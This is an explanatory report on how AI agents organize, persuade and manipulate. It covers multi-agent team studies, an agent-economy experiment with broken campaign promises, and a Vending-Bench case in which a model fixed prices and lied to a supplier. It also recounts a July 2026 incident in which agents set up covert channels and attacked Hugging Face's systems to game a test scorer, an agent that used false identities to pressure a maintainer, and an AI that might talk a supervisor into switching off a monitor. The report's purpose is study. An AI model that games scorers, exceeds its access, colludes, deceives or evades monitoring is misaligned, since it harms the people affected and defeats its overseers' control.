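In 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced the AI Economist, which designed income taxes for a small simulated economy. Simulated workers gathered materials and built houses for money while a planner set the tax rates, and both learned by trial and error. In that economy, the planner's taxes balanced equality and output better than a standard formula from tax theory. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Members write their opinions, rank the drafts and criticize the winner, which the machine then revises. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. In both cases, researchers chose the problem and told the system what counted as success.

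Researchers have more recently studied how to organize AI agents themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and a program joins their answers. In a centralized team, one agent hands out the work and checks it. In a decentralized team, all the agents debate one another. A hybrid team has a leader and some direct discussion between agents. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table shows average success rates for some of the 260 configurations.

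| Tasks | Single agent | Team | Kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralized |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralized |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralized |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | Independent |

Teams of agents performed between 81 per cent better and 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Financial analysis suits a team because several agents can search different sources at once. Making a wall in Minecraft suits a single agent, which looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and makes the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the stock and a third to make the wall, although only the third job was necessary. The messages between them took computing that they could have used for the task.

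Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could already do more than 45 per cent of the tasks. But in office work, the decentralized team did slightly better than single agents, which already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Their statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance on cases held back for testing, although it correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87 per cent of them. They tested no model newer than 2025. If the pattern holds for better models, an agent will have less use for a team as it becomes able to do more tasks alone.

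Checking one another's work seems to help, but how much depends on the measure. Errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones when measured by the extra work they caused. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

The size of a team matters too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of agents building web applications used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per agent when they had about eight agents. Beyond that, each extra agent raised both the total and the average. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

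A program can also choose the team. Kim and colleagues cite a system that searches for a suitable arrangement for each query and matches the performance of other systems at 6 to 45 per cent of their cost. This comes close to automating a manager's job, and a company could use it to keep improving its management techniques. But the system searches because somebody built it to do so and gave it a score to maximize.

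### Six agents and three jobs a day

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) let agents trade, lend, vote and bargain, but did not tell them whether or how to do so. The researchers ran 24 simulated worlds for 25 days each, with six agents per world. The agents used OpenAI's GPT models in half of the worlds and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in the other half.

Every agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to keep running and 0.08 units each time it called its language model. An agent dropped out when it ran out of energy, which would happen within two weeks if it earned none. Each day brought three cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only the agent given a puzzle could earn its reward. There were six agents, so some got no puzzle each day. The agents could send public or private messages, stand for election, vote, and transfer energy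 to one another.

Zhang and Shang also ran one extra world without puzzles. Its agents sent 83 messages and chose leaders who handed out public resources, but they never transferred energy to one another. All six eventually dropped out with energy left because they reached a separate limit on model use.

In the 12 main worlds with puzzles, agents made 86 transfers, worth about 135 units. In 34 cases, the recipient had too little before the transfer to pay its next daily charge. The transfer covered the charge in 32 of these cases, and the recipient was still running afterwards in 30. Across all 24 worlds, agents also made 20 loans that the borrower at least partly repaid, promised access to work 54 times and traded votes for work 8 times.

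Zhang and Shang searched the agents' messages for these deals and found 169 possible promises, but many were only requests or hypothetical offers. They counted only promises that named the candidate, the recipient, the task and the election. In one case, an agent offered another agent one of the three puzzles in return for its support. The first agent won the election, gave the puzzles to three other agents, and later admitted that it had broken its promise.

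The main experiment tested whether elected leaders matter only when they have real power. In six worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the agents held the same kind of election, but a program handed out the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member has everything. The average of the coefficients for puzzle access and energy was 0.085 higher when the leader had real power (0.122 higher in the GPT worlds and 0.047 higher in the DeepSeek worlds).

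Almost all of this came from energy, where inequality rose by 0.149. Inequality in the number of puzzles rose by only 0.020. Leaders gave themselves more of the work, and they may have chosen the puzzles with the highest rewards. But their power also made the system more reliable. They left puzzles unassigned on about 2.7 fewer days, and the longest time an agent went without work fell by 1.5 days.

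The statistical support for the result is thin. There are 400 ways to relabel which worlds had a powerful leader while keeping three of each kind in each model family. The p value was 0.025, which means that 10 of the 400 give a difference at least as large as the real one. Zhang and Shang had set 0.025 as the highest value they would accept, so the result only just passed. However, the difference stayed positive whichever world they left out.

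The finding about work is weaker still, because it depends on a single world without puzzles. That world had no transfers, but neither did two of the 12 main worlds, which had plenty of work to compete for, so the result could easily be a coincidence.

In the remaining 12 worlds, Zhang and Shang changed one feature at a time. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents rescued one another, and replacing political words with neutral symbols did not stop them competing for office. Making energy symbolic, so that running out no longer mattered, had the largest effect. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in comparable worlds, while promises of work rose from 9 to 36. Agents stopped helping one another survive but kept campaigning for control of the puzzles.

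Of the 40 transfers that disappeared, 39 were in GPT worlds, while all of the additional promises were in DeepSeek worlds. There were only two symbolic-energy worlds per model family, so this too could be chance. But if the situation alone determined which techniques were useful, the choice of model should not make so much difference. This suggests that how a company trains its models affects which social techniques they tend to use.

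These agents already had elections and a way to transfer energy, and work was scarce. They had also learned from human writing, which includes many examples of loans and broken campaign promises. The experiment shows that agents will use such techniques when no one suggests a strategy, but not that they would have created elections or a currency without already having them, or that their techniques improved over the 25 days.

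In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and negotiates with suppliers by email. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its rivals to fix prices. It had also falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else, to get a better deal. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. They did not mention price fixing, and the model thought of the agreement itself. However, price fixing is an old technique, and a model could have learned about it from any economics textbook.

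### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test their cybersecurity skills. It meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began leaving messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They mainly hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could get passing scores on tasks that were probably impossible.

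These agents organized themselves, although nobody had asked them to or given them a message board. They took names so that others could reply to them, and marked messages as questions, offers or results. They divided the work and appointed "owners" for parts of it. An agent could ask the others to hold off on something, or announce a plan and give them a chance to veto it. METR lists these methods under the heading "social technology", which is also Nelson's term.

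Some of the methods improved within days. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox because the main list of messages had grown too long, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent with the same problem had the same idea, apparently independently, and told others how to use its mailbox, which had received 12 messages by 11 July. A third agent deliberately copied a mailbox that used the new format, and its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries. This resembles how technology evolves in Nelson's account, through trial and copying.

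On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action it had not intended. In response, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, so that a reader could check that they came from the same sender as before. At least 19 agents adopted the method that day and signed 429 messages, but one of them acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

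The agents also developed something like management. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator, often through other agents it had delegated to. The coordinator also appointed recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and ask them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances of success. One reluctant agent was told that it had nothing to lose and that the results could save hundreds of others, and it seems to have agreed.

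The organization often worked badly. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives examples of agents that refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. The whole effort also rested on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version did not, and many agents already had an answer that would have passed.

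This is the strongest evidence so far that AI agents will improve social techniques without being told to, but it falls well short of showing that almost any capable agent would. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the others ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the agents in the test never joined the message board. The improvements METR describes fixed problems the agents had already run into, such as a crowded message list. In none of the examples did an agent study coordination in general in the hope that it would be useful later.

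METR's account has limits. Its three investigators had six days to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. Those agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The reading agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

### Imitation, training or reasoning

One explanation is that the agents were imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of mailboxes, project managers and digital signatures, so an agent that finds a place to leave messages may do what people would do there. This would explain why so many of the conventions looked familiar. It explains their timing less well, since agents set up mailboxes when the list became too long and began signing messages after a case of mistaken identity.

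OpenAI gives more weight to training as a cause. It had trained its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In its technical report, OpenAI says some agents then began to improvise their own channels during training, even when the tool was unavailable. Training reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

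This explanation predicts a rise during training. But the model was presumably becoming more capable at the same time, so it may also have become better at seeing how others could help. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the account comes only from the company that trained the model.

Two smaller experiments provide some outside evidence. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) recreated parts of the incident and added a line to the agents' instructions saying they had been trained to collaborate effectively when it helped. The agents then contacted others much more often. The paper calls this crude evidence for the training explanation. Telling a model that it has had some training is very different from giving it that training, and the line may simply have worked as a suggestion.

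In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), 70 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on an isolated network, and half of them lacked a key they needed to finish. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 asked for it on a board nobody had told them to use, the first 62 seconds after the run began. All 35 read other agents' posts. So agents can take this first step without OpenAI's particular training. But Anthropic's training may also have encouraged collaboration, and asking for help is much simpler than inventing signatures or appointing recruiters.

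The third explanation is that the agents worked out that other agents could help them. Their written reasoning often fits this explanation. The agent that started the main message board noted that others might be working on the same task or a related one, and asked for ideas. The tasks that agents discussed on the board also fit. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones discussed. The agents that organized were mostly those that could not succeed alone, as one would expect if the value of social techniques depends on whether an agent needs others.

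METR had AI agents classify the reasons, sometimes several, that each of 100 agents gave for joining the attack. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was cited by 97 agents, 66 cited getting access or tools that the whole group could use, and 21 cited helping their peers or returning a favour. This suggests that most were pursuing their original goal of passing the test. But the reasons a model writes before it acts may not cause the action, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

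The volunteers are harder to explain by instrumental reasoning, because an agent that wants only to pass its own task has no reason to risk it for others. Some volunteers thought they had already lost any chance of passing, so they had little to lose by helping, but this does not explain why they helped at all. METR found very few explicit trades and no clear free-riding, and agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything in return. They may have valued other agents' success for its own sake, or training may have taught them to act as one team. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) argues that it is difficult to tell from the public evidence whether agents valued one another's success for its own sake or as a means to something else.

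The setting also had a large effect. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that ordinary users get. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of the incident. In that model, if one feature of the environment has a particular value, no agent ever attacks, however quickly it makes discoveries and however much it cares about the group. An agent's behaviour in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its general tendencies, and an agent that behaves well in a safe setting may still have the tendency to organize.

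The three explanations can all be partly true. Training may have made the agents inclined to look for partners, while human writing supplied the conventions and an impossible task gave them a reason to begin. Training is the best-supported explanation of why these particular models were so ready to cooperate, even when doing so left them worse off. Reasoning better explains which agents joined and when they changed their methods.

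### An experiment that could separate them

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to vary the training, the benefits of cooperation and the techniques that work. They could start with copies of the same model and train one group on tasks that each agent does alone, and another for the same amount of time on tasks that reward collaboration. After checking that both groups were equally good at the tasks themselves, they would put the agents into matched populations, like those Törnberg proposes, and give them harmless puzzles on a closed network. The agents would share a notebook for storing results, and nobody would tell them that it could also carry messages.

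In some worlds, other agents would hold information that an agent needed. In others, every agent could finish alone, and writing to others would use up time. The researchers could also make familiar methods fail. For example, the notebook might keep pages that agents arranged by the shape of the puzzle but delete any page with an agent's name at the top, so ordinary mailboxes would not work.

A last comparison would test whether agents improve their techniques only when they expect the improvement to save more steps than it takes. Suppose a better message format takes 200 steps to develop and saves one step per message. As with the contract form, it is worth developing only for an agent that expects to send more than 200 messages. Researchers could tell some agents that they had 100 messages left to send and others that they had 1,000. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation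 is the main cause.

| Comparison | Imitation of human text | Habits from training | Instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary or collaborative training | Little difference | Much more contact after collaborative training | Little difference between equally capable agents |
| Others can help or cannot | Contact in both cases | Contact in both cases, after collaborative training | Contact mainly when others can help |
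| Familiar methods fail | Agents keep trying them | Agents keep using what training rewarded | Agents look for a method that works |
| 100 or 1,000 messages left | Little difference | Little difference | Agents improve the format only with 1,000 left |

The results might not fit a single explanation. Collaborative training could make a model behave like an instrumental reasoner by teaching it to reason well about when to cooperate. The experiment could show that the agent was responding to the benefits and drawbacks of cooperating, but researchers would have to compare the two training groups to find out where it had learned to do so. They would also need to repeat the experiment with models from several companies before drawing conclusions about capable agents in general.

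Testing whether a condition makes a technique more likely to appear would take many more worlds than Zhang and Shang ran. Agents in the same world influence one another, so a thousand agents on one message board count as one observation of whether a technique appears. Suppose mailboxes appear in 20 per cent of worlds under one condition and 50 per cent under another. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 40 worlds per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and with six they would usually miss it.

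## Where persuasion and incentives become manipulation

The agents that set up mailboxes and appointed recruiters in July 2026 were mostly organizing one another, but agents also use social techniques on people. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer.

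Almost everyone would call that manipulation. It is harder to say whether a well-chosen fact, a bonus or a pre-ticked box can also be manipulation. An AI working on better ways to persuade and contract could improve any of these, so how much of its progress would count as manipulation depends on how broadly the term is defined.

### What makes influence manipulative

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same three writers, adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. A betting app that worked out when a gambler's resolve was lowest and sent him an offer then would fit both parts of the definition.

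Robert Noggle surveys the alternatives in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). He points out that much manipulation isn't hidden. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parents know what the teenager is doing and why.

Other philosophers say manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. If this means bypassing reason completely, guilt trips and exaggeration don't count, because the target still thinks about what to do. If it means any influence other than giving reasons, then dressing up for a job interview counts. Massimo Renzo avoids both problems by saying that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond properly to the reasons she has. But one then has to say which reasons matter, for example the ones she recognizes or the ones that really apply to her.

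On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, undeserved guilt, or too much attention to a minor point. Iago, for example, tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Philosophers disagree about who decides what is faulty. Claudia Mills thinks the manipulator must know that his reasons are bad, while Jason Hanna uses an objective standard. The difference matters for AI systems, which often make false claims without any clear sign that they know the claims are false.

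Nagging and emotional blackmail work by pressure rather than trickery. For example, a patient might take a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. She hasn't convinced him, and he could still say no, but it would be awkward. Many writers therefore count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. Noggle himself proposed in 2025 that both work by inducing a mistake. On his account, trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure leads the person to choose against their own better judgement.

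Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest four marks to look for in an AI system: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. A video recommender, for instance, may have an incentive to make its users more predictable. Carroll and colleagues add that a system won't necessarily act on an incentive. Thorstad similarly distinguished what would help an agent from what it is likely to pursue.

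Intent is harder to apply to a machine. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use a definition that doesn't require human-like thought. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other places to look for intent, including the designer's or user's aims. It also suggests asking whether someone could have foreseen the harm, as courts do in negligence cases.

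### Five ways to win over a village council

Suppose the malaria agent wants a village council to agree to hand out mosquito nets, and its training rewarded it for signed agreements. The table applies the definitions to five methods the agent could use. The agent plans all five, and each could bring it a reward, so the table leaves out intent and incentive.

| Method | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Covertness and harm |
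|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate argument: true case numbers from nearby villages | No | No | No, unless it left out contrary figures | No | Open and harmless |
| Tailored appeal: it learns that the chair fears losing her seat and stresses how popular nets are | Yes, if she can't tell that it picked the point for her | No, because she still weighs the point | Only if it makes the point seem more important than it is | No | Partly covert, with little harm if the nets work |
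| Bonus scheme: a public payment for each household that hangs a net | No | No | No | Slight, or more if the village badly needs money | Open, and harmless if the terms are fair |
| Default option: the form enrols every household that doesn't tick a box | Often, because people may not notice a default | Yes, for households that never think about it | Only if people mistake the default for advice | No, unless leaving is hard work | Partly covert, with little harm if leaving is easy |
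| False identity: letters from invented mothers in the next village | Yes | No, because the council still reasons, though from a false premise | Yes | Yes, if the letters plead or threaten | Covert, and harmful if the council had good reason to refuse |

The false identity counts as manipulation on most of these definitions. A strict bypassing account excludes it, which is a good reason to reject that account. The tailored appeal and the default are harder to classify because it depends on what the council notices and how easily it can refuse.

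Noggle disagrees with defenders of defaults who say that choosing one deliberately can't be manipulation because a form has to have some default. In his example, passengers on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door and make him late for his interview. The malaria agent likewise can't excuse its choice of default by saying that it had to choose one. It could avoid much of the problem by telling households about the default and making it easy to opt out of.

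A bonus usually changes what the council has reason to do without interfering with its judgement. If the payment makes the agreement worth the trouble, the council can see this and sign. But suppose the agent finds out that the council must pay its staff on Friday and offers a bonus that expires on Thursday. The agent is now using the council's need for money to stop it from thinking the deal over. On Joel Rudinow's account, this offer is manipulative because the agent aims its pressure at a supposed weakness that will keep the council from resisting. On Noggle's account, the offer is manipulative only if the council signs against its better judgement.

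The workshop owner who talked her joiners out of their lunch hour could have paid them for it, which would have been an ordinary incentive. Sulking at anyone who stopped work at noon would also have been an incentive, but it would have been a form of pressure and probably manipulation.

Most philosophers don't think manipulation is always wrong on balance, so it could matter that the nets save lives, but many think there is a presumption against it. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may do the right thing, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. If that is correct, harm can make manipulation worse but isn't what makes it wrong. Susser and his co-authors think the deeper damage is to people's autonomy, their ability to make their own decisions. *Autonomy and online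 manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a given technology reduces autonomy. Either way, the malaria agent couldn't justify inventing mothers just by counting the cases it prevented, since true case numbers might have persuaded the council too.

### A prosecutor who never lies

Four of the five methods involve no false statement. An example from economics shows how much someone can sway an audience without one, even if the audience reasons perfectly.

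In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009), a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She thinks a wrongful conviction is as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent. (At exactly 50 per cent she has no preference, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts.) Before any investigation, she and the prosecutor both put the chance of guilt at 30 per cent.

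The prosecutor decides what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full result. If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. His best choice is a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the judge then convicts 60, of whom 30 are innocent.

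| Test result | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

When the test points to guilt, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the defendant really is guilty:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The judge convicts all 60 defendants the test points to, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions. He can't get more convictions than this, because if the test pointed to one more innocent person, the chance of guilt would fall to 30 in 61, just under half, and she would acquit everyone.

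Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the 30 per cent she started with. They do, because she is 50 per cent sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40. The prosecutor gains because she convicts whenever the chance of guilt reaches a cut-off. Once she has enough doubt to acquit, more doubt does him no harm, so he leaves her certain of innocence in the acquittals and barely sure enough to convict in the rest. If she instead set each sentence at ten years multiplied by the chance of guilt, the average sentence would be three years whatever test he used, so his choice would gain him nothing.

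The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's test. If she acquitted everyone without an investigation, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With his test, she convicts 60 people, 30 of them correctly, and correctly acquits the other 40, so she is still right in 70 cases. A perfect test would have made her right in all 100.

On most of the definitions, this is not manipulation, because the prosecutor hides nothing, applies no pressure and gives the judge no false belief, and the judge uses her reason throughout. Renzo's account gives more reason to call it manipulation, because the prosecutor deliberately chose evidence that would make the judge worse at telling the guilty from the innocent than a better test would have. But she knows this, so she can at least complain about the test or ask for another. It seems more accurate to say that he has a great deal of power over her decision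 because he controls what she can find out.

The case changes if the judge doesn't know how he chose the test. Suppose she thinks it wrongly implicates only one innocent person in ten. When it points to guilt, she will put the chance of guilt at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 81 per cent, although the true chance is 50 per cent. He could report every result truthfully and still mislead her. If he knows about her mistake and relies on it, this is hidden influence and trickery. So influence can be manipulation even without lies. An AI that chooses which true facts to present is often in his position, because its audience rarely knows what it left out.

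### How well AI systems persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how persuasive AI systems are and what makes them so, in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The researchers told the models to persuade people using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. They compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

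Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to what the researchers knew about the person, which many people worry about, added less than half a point on average.

The researchers also checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other strategies.

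The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a source of persuasiveness, perhaps because a model that needs more facts runs out of ones it can state correctly. To test whether false claims persuade people better than true ones, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The researchers later compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The human persuaders included online workers, the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Most could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions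 compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems, average of the first two studies | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

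In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

These effects faded. In the experiments on opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and their conversations on political questions typically lasted about 14 minutes. It might be much harder for an AI to hold people's attention that long outside a study.

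Giving someone 37 relevant claims is ordinary argument if they are true and she has time to consider them. It is closer to trickery if some are false and they come too fast for her to check any. On Mills's account, it would be trickery only if the model knew its reasons were bad, which is hard to establish. Michael Klenk's account fits better. He thinks a manipulator uses a method without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the other person. A system trained only to change minds fits this description well, even if most of what it says is true.

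### What optimizing for persuasion rewards

In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, chose the reply it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for less accuracy.

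One reason to expect this is that honest methods are only some of the methods available, so the most persuasive method overall is at least as persuasive as the most persuasive honest one. Suppose the best honest reply shifts someone's opinion by 10 points and a misleading one shifts it by 10.1. An agent that cares only about persuasion will choose the misleading reply, even though the honest one is almost as persuasive. If it gave accuracy even a little weight, it would choose the honest one.

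This argument holds only if misleading methods sometimes work better, and the test with made-up information showed no sign that they do. Accuracy can still suffer. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16 per cent. People in the most persuasive conditions would therefore have read between six and seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one across all conditions.

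Other evidence suggests that models will find manipulative tactics on their own if they have a hidden aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. But the researchers supplied the objectives, so this shows what the agents could do for a purpose someone gave them. Google DeepMind (2026) therefore measures both propensity and efficacy, which are roughly how readily a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

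The usual reply is that dishonesty doesn't work for long. Suppose the malaria agent saves one hour on each deal by presenting honest evidence and two hours by exaggerating. After each exaggerated deal, there is some chance that the council finds out and tells all the other councils, which then refuse to deal with the agent. The table shows the average number of hours the agent saves.

| Deals available | Honest evidence | Exaggeration, 10% chance of discovery | Exaggeration, 1% chance of discovery |
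|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 19 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 127 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |

Honesty is the better strategy once the agent has 17 deals ahead of it if the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, or 160 deals if the chance is 1 per cent. The reply is therefore sound for an agent that expects many more deals with people who are likely to catch it, but weaker for one with a short horizon, such as a model running Vending-Bench's one-year business.

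Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether the other person thought it had lied. But their participants had only one conversation to judge from. Over several years, customers can compare experiences, journalists can check claims, and rivals have a reason to expose one another's falsehoods. A company that uses the same AI with a million customers could lose many of them after one scandal, while an agent that can take a new name each time it is caught loses much less. This is one reason false identities are so useful to a manipulator.

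Reputation doesn't stop the prosecutor either. He never lies, and his method works only because the judge can rely on his reports, so a reputation for honesty would make him more persuasive. He could still choose tests that revealed as little to her as he liked.

### Where developers set the threshold

AI developers have to decide when a model's power to influence people becomes dangerous enough to need special precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models with manipulative capabilities good enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and be reasonably expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.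 Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage.

This threshold depends mainly on the size of the effect and the resulting harm. It doesn't specify whether secrecy, deception or pressure makes a capability manipulative. That may be sensible for a company that has to test models before philosophers agree on a definition, but it leaves unclear how to treat a model that causes great harm by choosing which true facts to present. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't show that any model has crossed the threshold, since a 14-point change in a survey answer is far from severe harm.

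In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as by restricting the use of its models for political campaigning.

Google DeepMind also classes harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to manipulate others. An AI that manipulated people for its own purposes would come closer to a separate threshold, which covers models with enough situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight that they might undermine human control. That threshold doesn't mention persuasion. It would presumably still cover a model that persuaded its supervisor to switch off a monitor, but evaluators would miss this danger if they tested only whether the model could disable the monitor without human help.

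## When better coordination becomes power over others

An AI that talked its supervisor into switching off a monitor would gain power over the supervisor, whether or not it manipulated anyone. The prosecutor who chose his test cleverly had power over the judge, though he never lied to her. So an AI that got better at persuading, contracting and managing could leave people with less control over their own affairs, even if it used only honest methods. It could also let them do things they had never been able to do, an effect for which sociologists have a separate name.

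### Power with others and power over them

Many writers have treated power as a fixed stock, so that anyone who gains some takes it from someone else. Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, finds this idea in ancient Chinese philosophy, Thucydides and Machiavelli. Hobbes wrote that equal powers destroy each other when opposed. But he also defined a man's power more generally as his present means of obtaining some future good, and two people can both acquire more means.

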